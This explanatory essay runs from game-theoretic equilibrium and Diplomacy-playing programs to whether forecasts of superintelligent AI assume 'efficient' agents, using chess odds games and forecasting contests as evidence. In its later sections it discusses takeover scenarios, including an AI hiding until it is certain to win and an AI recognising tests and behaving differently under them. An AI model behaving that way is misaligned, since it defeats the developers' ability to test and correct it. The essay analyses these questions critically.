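In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock half the time will play paper. A rational opponent who can work this out will play scissors, so the player should expect scissors and play rock, and so on. The only belief consistent with this reasoning is that the opponent will play each move with equal probability.

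Kadane and Larkey accepted that a player may have beliefs about the opponent's beliefs, but held that in a single game only the belief about what the opponent will do affects the choice. This is arithmetically correct, because q(t) is the only probability in the sum. But it doesn't fully answer Harsanyi, who objected to how the player arrives at q(t). The opponent's expectations are often good evidence of what the opponent will do.

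Harsanyi's argument also has a gap. It gives each player a reason to play an equilibrium strategy if the other will, but no reason to expect that the other will. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, remarks that many people will see this as "a plain old circular argument". The gap is especially wide in rock-paper-scissors, where even a player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium strategy has no reason to do the same.

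The premise is also false of most real opponents, including the masters in Jansen's endgames and the amateurs who lose to a chess bot that plays without a queen. Harsanyi wrote that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program later took a similar approach, using equilibrium play as its starting estimate of the opponent.

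The argument continued into the next year's issues, where *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said the differences still mattered to managers.

### Equilibrium as a result of beliefs

The mathematician Robert Aumann tried to derive equilibrium from the players' beliefs. His model lists the possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything anyone might be unsure about, including each player's move. A player knows some facts about the true state, including their own move, and works out probabilities for the rest.

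He then assumes that in every state, each player chooses the move with the highest expected payoff given what they know. He also assumes that the players share a common prior, meaning that they all assign the same probabilities to the states before anyone learns anything private. Under this second assumption, players disagree only because they have different information.

Aumann proves that the players' moves must then form a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everybody knows, and privately tells each player which move to make. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the referee draws each player's move independently.

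The proof takes only a few lines, because the state of the world can serve as the referee. Each player's move is the best one given everything they know, so it is also the best on average across all the states in which they make that move. This is the condition for obeying the referee.

A correlated equilibrium can be better for everyone than independent choices. In the game of chicken, suppose two players get 6 each if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. A referee picks with equal probability one of the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, and tells each player only their own instruction. A player told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction, so obeying yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player told to hold firm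 knows that the other will give way, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. Each player averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the Nash equilibrium in which both choose at random.

Such gains are impossible in two-player zero-sum games. Every correlated equilibrium in these games is a combination of minimax strategies, so Aumann's assumptions lead to the play that Harsanyi recommended. Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, add that the only score a player can rationally expect is the game's minimax value.

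Aumann also interprets the random choices differently. He found it hard to believe that serious people would settle important decisions by tossing a coin. In his model, each player knows what they will do, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it.

### Two players who both expect to win

Aumann's result depends heavily on the common prior, as one of his own examples shows. The table gives the points that one player, Row, wins from the other, Column.

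| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Row plays B | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Row plays C | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The minimax strategies are A and X. Row can guarantee one point by playing A, and Column can limit the loss to one point by playing X.

Now suppose each player feels sure they can outguess the other. Row chooses B and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Column has chosen Y. Row therefore expects to win 9 × ⅔ − 9 × ⅓ = 3 points, more than the 2 that Row would win by playing A against Y or Z. Column has chosen Y and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Row has chosen C, so Column also expects to win 3 points. Both are maximising expected utility. Each can even know what the other believes and that the other is rational, but they can't both be right, because the game is zero-sum.

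In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) argue that players should avoid such disagreements because an outsider could profit from them. In their setup, the outsider offers each player a side bet that pays the score of the player's chosen move minus the score another move would have earned.

Suppose the other moves are A for Row and X for Column. Each player expects to gain a point from the bet, so both accept. If the moves are B and Y, Row collects 9 − 2 = 7 from the outsider, while Column pays 9 + 2 = 11. The outsider keeps 4 points, and the result is the same for every combination of B or C with Y or Z. Nau and McCardle prove that a combination of moves is safe from this kind of sure loss exactly when it can occur in a correlated equilibrium. On their account, players who avoid such losses behave as if they had a common prior, so there is no need to assume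 one.

However, this is a loss for the two players combined. If Row's belief is correct, Row gains from both the game and the side bet, and Column bears the whole loss. The argument therefore gives the pair a reason to settle their disagreement, but not a reason for a well-informed player to stop exploiting a badly informed one.

Aumann's critics also question how much he derived. According to *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, assuming that everyone believes in everyone's rationality is equivalent to assuming equilibrium play, and the prior is a mathematical device that no player holds. Sugden (1991) describes an underlying tension in game theory, where a player must regard the opponent's choice both as a fact of nature, like the weather, and as the decision of someone equally rational.

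### When beliefs depend on the player's own strategy

An opponent, unlike nature, might react to a player's options. *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) shows that this makes it difficult even to define a player's beliefs. Beliefs are usually defined by which bets the player would accept, but a bet on what the opponent will do changes what the player stands to gain, so the opponent may respond by doing something else.

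They solve this by having the player compare the available strategies only with lotteries over the game's outcomes, which leaves the game unchanged. Given some standard assumptions about consistent preferences, the player then acts as if it assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves and maximises expected utility. They suggest that a game's value to a player is the expected score of the best strategy under those probabilities, and that the opponent need not play well in any sense. Aumann therefore shares Kadane and Larkey's rule for choosing a strategy, and his theorem adds a special case in which the rule and equilibrium agree.

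Kadane and Larkey's sum keeps q(t) fixed while the player compares strategies. That is reasonable against a stranger in a single game, but not against someone who can study the player's strategy first. Against such an opponent, the sum should replace q(t) with q(t | s), the probability that the opponent uses t if the player uses s. If the opponent is certain to find the best response to any s, the expected score of s is its worst-case score, and the best choice is the minimax strategy.

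The expected-utility rule therefore recommends minimax to a player who believes the opponent will have worked out whatever strategy the player chooses. An ideal player would adopt it when that belief is roughly true. It was true of the researchers who trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and of the programmer who predicted the random-number generator in Billings's contest, but it isn't true of most people who play a chess bot.

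### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who doesn't know what to believe about its opponent can protect itself by playing a minimax strategy. An equilibrium strategy no longer offers that protection when there are three or more players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) explains why with the example of a married couple choosing between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, the wife gets 3 and the husband gets 2. If both go to the football match, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing.

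Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria for the couple. If the wife goes to the opera and the husband goes to the football, each is playing an equilibrium strategy, yet each gets the worst possible result. Adding a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the couple receive turns this into a three-player zero-sum game without changing the couple's choices or payoffs.

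In the third equilibrium, each spouse picks their own favourite three-fifths of the time. The wife then averages 1.2, but that depends on the husband keeping to his three-fifths. If he always goes to the football, she gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. She could guarantee herself an average of 1.2 by choosing the opera only two-fifths of the time, but that is not her strategy in any of the three equilibria.

Equilibrium strategies can still do well in practice, even without their guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in a three-player version of Kuhn poker. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and they chose the one that earlier researchers had identified as the most robust against the others those researchers had found. Its opponents were ten programs from a class project, which used methods ranging from hand-written rules to neural networks. The equilibrium program won the most, about 281,000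 chips, compared with 254,000 for the runner-up. This is only one result, from a small game against students' programs.

### SearchBot, a Diplomacy program

Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who captures 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them simultaneously. Units can support other players' units as well as their own side's, and winning without other players' support is nearly impossible. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

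If the survivors agree to a draw, one common system divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. The scores always add to 100%, so the average score across the seven players is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that combines the two ideals. SearchBot uses a "blueprint", a neural network trained on 46,148 online games to imitate players with above-average ratings. Each turn, the blueprint generates likely sets of orders for all seven players, usually five for each unit a player has. SearchBot assumes that everyone will follow the blueprint from the next turn on. For the current turn, it looks for an equilibrium among the generated orders and plays its own part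 of it.

It finds this equilibrium by regret matching, a simpler relative of the algorithm behind many of the poker programs. The program simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done for each player and adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, called its regret. In the next simulation, each player chooses among the alternatives with positive regret, with probability proportional to that regret. With seven players, this method no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium, only a looser form of Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

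Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which comes close to Kadane and Larkey's ideal player. It chooses from the same kind of suggestions, but it assumes that the other six players will follow the blueprint on the current turn too and plays the best reply to that. The table gives the average score of one copy of a program against six copies of another. DipNet is an older program that imitates human play.

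| One copy of | Six DipNets | Six blueprints | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot scores far more than SearchBot when its assumption about the other players is correct. It also does better against DipNet, which is similar but not identical to the blueprint. Against six SearchBots, its assumption is wrong and it scores below average, though not disastrously. SearchBot scores above average in every column, so searching for an equilibrium lowered its score against predictable players but protected it against better ones.

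SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games against people on the website webDiplomacy. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, for an average score of 26.6%, nearly twice the human average. It ranked 17th of 901 players in the site's no-press ratings, which account for opponents' strength.

### Estimating exploitability with seven players

Gray and colleagues worried that a program could do well at first and then badly once people adapted to it, so they also estimated its exploitability. Their definition differs from the two-player one: it is how much one player could gain by switching to a best response when all seven players are using the program's strategy. Seven players using the same strategy average 14.3% each, so exploitability is the best responder's average score minus 14.3%.

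This measures how far seven copies of the program are from an equilibrium, not how badly one copy could do if the other six players worked together against it. Six cooperating players could presumably defeat any seventh, however well it played, so that worst case would be a poor measure of skill.

The researchers first trained a neural network to exploit a fast imitation of SearchBot, because SearchBot itself takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for this kind of training. The trained exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, and at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint. The imitation is therefore exploitable by at least about 28 percentage points, and the blueprint by at least about 40. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable than its imitation. That is plausible, since the imitation plays worse, but nobody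 trained an exploiter against SearchBot itself.

They also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. One expert at a time played against six copies of the same program, for a total of 35 games per program.

| Six copies of | Experts' average score |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| Blueprint | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

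The experts exploited both programs that only imitate people, but did much worse than average against SearchBot, even though they faced it last and had the most practice by then. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans cannot exploit SearchBot. Thirty-five games are weak evidence for that, since people played KataGo for years without noticing the ring trap that a trained adversary later found.

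### Self-play without human data

Gray and colleagues checked whether separate runs of SearchBot's search might settle on incompatible equilibria, and found that the results were compatible. But all the runs started from the same blueprint, which gave SearchBot's copies an advantage when they played together. A program with a different background might settle on a different equilibrium.

Anton Bakhtin, one of SearchBot's designers, and colleagues found evidence of this in 2021. They trained an agent called DORA entirely through games against itself. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the minimax theorem applies and a strategy close to equilibrium is therefore safe against any opponent. In the seven-player game, DORA's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games, and it did poorly among them. For example, a player who supports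 a neighbour's attack gains nothing from it if the neighbour follows different conventions and orders something else.

Their remedy, in 2022, was to keep the agent close to human play. The agent maximises its expected score minus a penalty, λ, times a measure of how far its strategy is from one that imitates people. If h(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected score, the best strategy chooses a with probability proportional to

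h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one action, with an expected score of 0.20, 80% of the time and another, with an expected score of 0.30, 20% of the time. If λ is very large, the agent copies people and chooses the better action 20% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it chooses the better action about 40% of the time, and at λ = 0.02 about 97%. If people never choose an action, neither does the agent, however high the action's expected score. During training, the agent uses the same formula to predict the other players, so it expects them to play like people who also care about winning.

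Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

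## Which kind of competence forecasts of ideal AI agents assume

Forecasts about advanced AI often assume an ideal agent that makes no mistakes people could foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, defined this kind of agent in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the reference website Arbital. He and Nate Soares restated the idea in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the property relative efficiency because an agent has it relative to a particular observer and in a particular domain, such as chess or share prices.

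### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine very advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens won't get the number exactly right. But a person shouldn't expect them to guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, since the aliens can think of that too and allow for it. If the agent's estimate is a, the condition is

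the observer's best estimate, given a and everything else the observer knows = a

Their everyday example is the stock market. An uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario has no advantage, because the people selling to him have also heard of the game. If nobody in finance had heard of it, the first fund to find out would buy shares and push up the price until the information was worthless. A share price can turn out to be badly wrong, but very few people can predict in which direction.

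An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if its plan always satisfies its own preferences at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of. Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which seems to produce more paperclips. The listener can be confident that the AI won't choose X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks. The AI might not choose Y either, because there may be an even better plan.

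Chess players already treat much stronger opponents this way. When Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, an ordinary player looks for what they have missed. This makes sense only when the gap in skill is large, because an opponent who is only somewhat better will usually win but will sometimes make a blunder that the weaker player recognises. Carlsen is therefore efficient relative to most people but not relative to Stockfish.

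### How efficiency differs from the two measures

In the notation used for games, let t be the strategy of the actual opponent, and let O be the set of strategies that the observer can think of. An agent using strategy s is instrumentally efficient if

u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every s′ in O

Instrumental efficiency judges the agent only against t, the strategy of the opponent it is facing. Exploitability replaces t with the strategy that would do the agent the most damage, and average-case strength averages over a population of opponents. If O contained every possible strategy, an efficient agent's s would have to be a best response to t, which Kadane and Larkey's ideal player achieves when its beliefs are accurate. But O contains only the observer's ideas, so a mediocre agent can count as efficient if the observer can't suggest a better strategy.

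A player with zero exploitability can still fail to choose the best move against a particular opponent. In the earlier chess position with three moves, a minimax player might choose A, although B is equally safe and scores more on average against an opponent who might miss the only drawing reply. An observer who sees the trap and knows the opponent can tell that B is better.

Conversely, always-paper is highly exploitable but still a best response to the earlier opponent who favours rock. It is therefore efficient relative to every observer until that opponent changes strategy.

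The comparison must exclude the observer's private information. A person who has secretly decided to play scissors knows that rock would win, but an opponent who chooses something else hasn't made a foreseeable mistake. The scores should therefore be averages calculated from information the agent could also have. Arbital's market example has the same limit, because it concerns people who try to predict large price changes from public information, not company insiders, who might well succeed.

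A single discovery can make an agent inefficient even if the agent doesn't change. Before the ring trap became known, an amateur had little reason to doubt KataGo's moves. Anyone who has learned the trap can now see which stones KataGo should save, so KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to them in those positions. It isn't epistemically efficient there either, because its estimated 99% chance of winning is predictably too high.

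An efficient agent can also lose. An observer who sees how a plan would beat the agent can usually see a defence too, and an efficient agent will do at least as well as that defence would. But sometimes there is no defence. Walter Browne won his second game of queen against rook even though Belle played perfectly by the tablebase's standard. Similarly, no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to beat someone who plays rock-paper-scissors truly at random.

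### What different forecasts need

Forecasts about advanced AI make several kinds of claim, and relative efficiency supports some of them better than others.

| Forecast | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An AI would win a conflict with people | It has a high expected score against the people it would actually face, starting with the resources it would actually have |
| A particular human plan against the AI would fail | The AI notices the weaknesses that people could notice, and has a good enough reply |
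| The AI will act as a coherent utility maximiser | It has stable preferences about outcomes and acts on them consistently |

Winning a conflict depends on average-case strength against the opponents the AI would meet. An army can defeat a village even if the villagers can point out mistakes in its tactics. Relative efficiency best fits the forecast about human plans. Low exploitability would be a stronger guarantee than this forecast needs, because it covers every possible plan, and people can only try the ones they think of or find with computers.

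A commenter on the Arbital page had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on epistemic efficiency. The commenter wrote that people usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. In the commenter's view, efficiency would be enough to cause many of the effects people discuss but is necessary for almost none of them, and assuming it can even make the safety problem easier. The commenter was willing to assume, as a first step, an AI that is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

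The disagreement arose over corporations, which Yudkowsky argued are not superintelligences because people can often name something a company could do to increase its profits. The commenter thought this had little bearing on why people compare AI with corporations. An organisation can be powerful and pursue goals that its members or the public don't share, even if outsiders can see its mistakes.

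A commenter replying in the thread accepted that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but defended the concept as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something obviously foolish. The commenter also claimed that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't be superhuman at chess. That is hard to reconcile with the page, which describes chess programs as far stronger than any human, yet not so strong that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. In a later example, Leela lost to Cheese after giving away a piece for nothing, which an ordinary club player could have seen was a mistake.

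The page does allow a more limited comparison. An ordinary person without hours to think should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because they won't find a better move by studying the board. That is usually good advice, but one person's poor chances of correcting a program don't show that nobody can correct it.

### Winning with fewer resources

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap in chess ability partly by how many pieces the stronger player can give up and still win. They write that Carlsen would probably beat most people even if he played without one of his rooks. The result of a game therefore depends on both ability and resources, and so does a forecast about a conflict with AI.

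Some forecasts ignore the resources each side has. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He argued that the details of the fight don't matter because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal, the amateur who beat Stockfish with an extra queen, ran that experiment in response. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal objects that the same reasoning would prove that Stockfish reliably wins without its queen, which it doesn't.

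According to titotal, there is always some disadvantage that intelligence can't overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have nearly all the weapons, and the AI might still rely on humans for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI that people could control might then help them defeat a much more intelligent one.

titotal doesn't think chess shows how large the advantage would have to be. An extra queen gives a player 30% more material, but generals have won battles against much worse odds. The real world also has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side.

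The value of extra resources also depends on the skill of the people using them. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to a player of international master strength, 600 to one rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. People fighting an AI would similarly need to know how to use their extra resources.

A later chess bot, LeelaQueenOdds, weakened the evidence from this experiment. Reviewers of the LessWrong copy of the essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, point out that this bot plays far better without its queen than Stockfish does. One reviewer puts its blitz rating at 2630. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1100, like titotal, would score about one point in 6,700 games against it. With the same queen advantage, titotal won nine out of ten games against Stockfish.

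Stockfish is the stronger engine in ordinary chess, so its ordinary rating was a poor guide to how large a disadvantage an engine could overcome. A forecast based on the original games would have badly underestimated what a program designed for the task could do. But titotal's logical point still holds, because people can also beat the odds bots if they are strong enough or have enough time to think.

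Another reviewer thought that point was too obvious to need an experiment, since people already have it in mind when they ask why nobody could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The reviewer saw a harder question in how much intelligence can make up for a given lack of options, and doubted that chess could help answer it. They recommended research on AI control, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if the systems try to.

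Some of titotal's readers disputed the starting position instead. One argued that a hostile AI would hide until it was certain to win, so people would never get to fight it while it was weak. The same reader pointed out that people reliably beat the computer in strategy games where it gets far more resources than they do. Another considered an AI's knowledge a large resource in itself and expected the AI to think much faster than people.

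Deception could remove most of the advantage titotal describes. But an AI would need to be good at deception early on, when it has few resources and its developers can still inspect and test it. Miles's comparison with a grandmaster doesn't show that it would be, because a grandmaster starts with a full set of pieces and doesn't have to hide.

### Competence as a single scale

Yudkowsky's 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of people who deny that one player can simply be better than another. Mr. Humman, an amateur chess player, gives himself a 40% chance of beating an international master rated 2400. A woman named Tessa tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 to have that chance. Humman replies that no number can sum up a player, because each is better at some things and worse at others. After losing, he suggests that he and the master play as a team and cover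 each other's weaknesses.

Tessa argues that ratings work because if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. She says this is true but didn't have to be, and she doesn't claim that players have a number in their heads.

Tessa's claim that results mostly fit a single ranking is about average-case strength, and it holds well among people and programs that play in ordinary ways. The cycle between KataGo, amateurs and the adversary is an exception that researchers had to search for. Her claim allows for such exceptions, but this one means that a high rating is weak evidence of low exploitability. Humman's idea of a team would work even in this case, because an amateur who knew the ring trap could save KataGo from losing to the adversary.

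The master also limits his claim to chess. He tells Humman that the game's possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth", and that Humman surely knows many things outside chess that the master doesn't. A forecaster who ranks an AI above people on a single scale for everything would need evidence that abilities in research, politics, warfare and deception correlate as strongly as abilities within chess do. An AI could also win a conflict without being better than people at all of these.

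### Plans that people can foresee

Relative efficiency is most useful for rejecting stories in which a brilliant AI overlooks something obvious. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it. Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, how Ultron could have achieved its goals more effectively. Its suggestions included engineering a virus, so an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to avoid a plan whose flaws are obvious to a film audience.

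The same reasoning applies to plans against an AI. If the planners can see a way around their own plan, they should expect the AI to see it too. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and concludes that people shouldn't expect to find any winning move against a superintelligence.

An efficient AI does at least as well against a plan as the best reply the planners can think of. If they have looked hard for a good reply and found none, they can't infer from efficiency alone whether the AI has one. That depends on whether a good reply exists and how much better the AI is than they are at finding replies.

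KataGo is a reason to doubt that a very strong system will be efficient in the first place. It beats every professional in even games, yet it repeatedly makes a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid. A comment on the Arbital page offers a proof that this couldn't happen to a superintelligence:

1. The AI corrects any bias it knows about.
2. It is better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors.
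3. If a person could predict one of its errors, the AI could predict it too, and would already have corrected it.

The conclusion follows, but the second step assumes nearly everything that needs proving. People predict KataGo's errors with rings of stones better than KataGo does, so KataGo doesn't meet the assumption, and a forecaster would have to show that a future AI will meet it.

A related difficulty with the comparison to share prices is that those prices get corrected because traders who notice a mispriced share can profit by trading it. Arbital's page uses this to explain why companies are less efficient than the market in their shares. A company may keep a bad chief executive for years even though many investors know it is a mistake, because they can't make money by correcting it. The share price often rises as soon as the executive leaves.

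KataGo is more like the company. Players who learned the ring trap could use it to beat KataGo, but their wins didn't change the network. An AI that adjusted its strategy after losing would be closer to a market, although it might still miss errors that had not yet made it lose.

People who expect AI to be efficient can reply that KataGo is a narrow program that cannot read about its own losses or understand that an opponent has found a trick. They can also point out that a computer discovered the ring trap. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim about Carlsen's moves to people thinking without help, and an unaided amateur would have been very unlikely to find the trap.

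A forecast that human plans will fail therefore needs to specify what help people would have. An AI's developers may be able to copy it, reset it and test it in the same situation thousands of times, much as the researchers did with KataGo. That makes them far more dangerous opponents than a person who meets the AI once. Their advantage shrinks if the AI can recognise a test and behave differently, or if it changes before they use any weaknesses they have found.

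### What the agent wants

Whether a plan is instrumentally efficient depends on the agent's own preferences, so an observer has to know them to judge it. The rules of a game supply a payoff, but even in chess, whether a move is a mistake depends on what the player wants. A player who only wants to lose as slowly as possible is right to give away the queen to delay checkmate, though the same move would be a mistake for someone hoping for a draw.

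Some forecasts assume much more than efficiency. A companion page that Arbital summarises compares a paperclip maximiser to a time machine that always produces the output leading to the most paperclips. This agent chooses the best response to the actual future from every possible action. An agent that only matches people's best ideas could do far worse. The metaphor also assumes that everything the AI does serves a single goal.

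KataGo's victories provide no evidence for that assumption, because its developers chose its objective, which covers only games of Go. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the research group AI Impacts argues more broadly that economic pressure, training and arguments about consistent choice may all favour AI that is "goal-directed" in some sense, but that it isn't clear they favour the kind of goal-directedness that would lead an AI to try to control the universe.

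Competence and coherence are therefore separate properties. An AI with inconsistent goals could still defeat people in a particular conflict, just as a government with inconsistent policies can win a war, and a perfectly consistent AI could be too weak to achieve any of its goals.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests provide some evidence about epistemic efficiency because they record what an AI and its human rivals each believed before anyone knew the answer. Contests compare forecasters with one another because a forecaster's record means little on its own. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

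Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series called FutureEval in which AI bots compete against its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. The professionals have three days for each question and can read one another's forecasts, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots, which it selects using other questions. For yes-or-no questions, the team forecast is the median. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

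100 × ln(the bot team's probability / the professional team's probability)

If the bots gave the event a 60% chance and the professionals 50%, the bots score about +18. The table gives the average score per question.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
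| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the difference in the summer was far too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots also did well in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On August 20 a bot was in first place, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists AI agents in five of the top ten places. AI systems finished in the top two places when the contest ended in September.

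These are average-case results, and a tie between the two teams suggests that the bots are not efficient relative to the professionals. Suppose two events both happen, and the bots had given them probabilities of 80% and 40%, while the professionals had given them 40% and 80%. The teams tie, but someone who averaged their forecasts would have said 60% for each event and beaten both teams by 5.9 points per question.

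Under this scoring rule, the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of their two scores, and strictly better if the forecasts differ. If the teams are equally good overall but sometimes disagree, a professional who could see the bots' forecasts could therefore improve on them by averaging them with their own. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and the bots nearly caught up by winning many of the others by larger margins. So the teams disagreed often, and each probably knew something the other didn't. By the same argument, the professionals weren't efficient relative to the bots.

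A more direct test would show people a forecast and see whether they could improve it. FutureEval doesn't do this, because the professionals can't see the bots' forecasts. Another contest, ForecastBench, does something similar with market prices. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many entrants see the price from ten days before their forecast is due, which they can copy or change.

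The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences in the questions. It did not establish whether the AI systems or the superforecasters could improve on the market.

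Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the same data to compare the entries with the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly unfair to the entrants because it used the price on the day their forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one they had seen.

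ForecastBench's own AI models were also less accurate than the older price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, copying the price they were shown would have scored 70.9. The models scored 68.1 when they could see the price and 51.5 when they couldn't. On average, departing from the price they saw made their forecasts less accurate, as happens when someone tries to correct an estimate that is efficient relative to them.

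The superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the company Cassi AI came closest to beating the market. Each did significantly better than the market price when Dominus tested it alone. Other people had already singled out both entries, so Dominus didn't pick them merely for having the best results out of 527. If the results hold up, market prices are efficient relative to most AI forecasters but not relative to the best people or the best AI system. The evidence for the superforecasters comes from only 57 questions.
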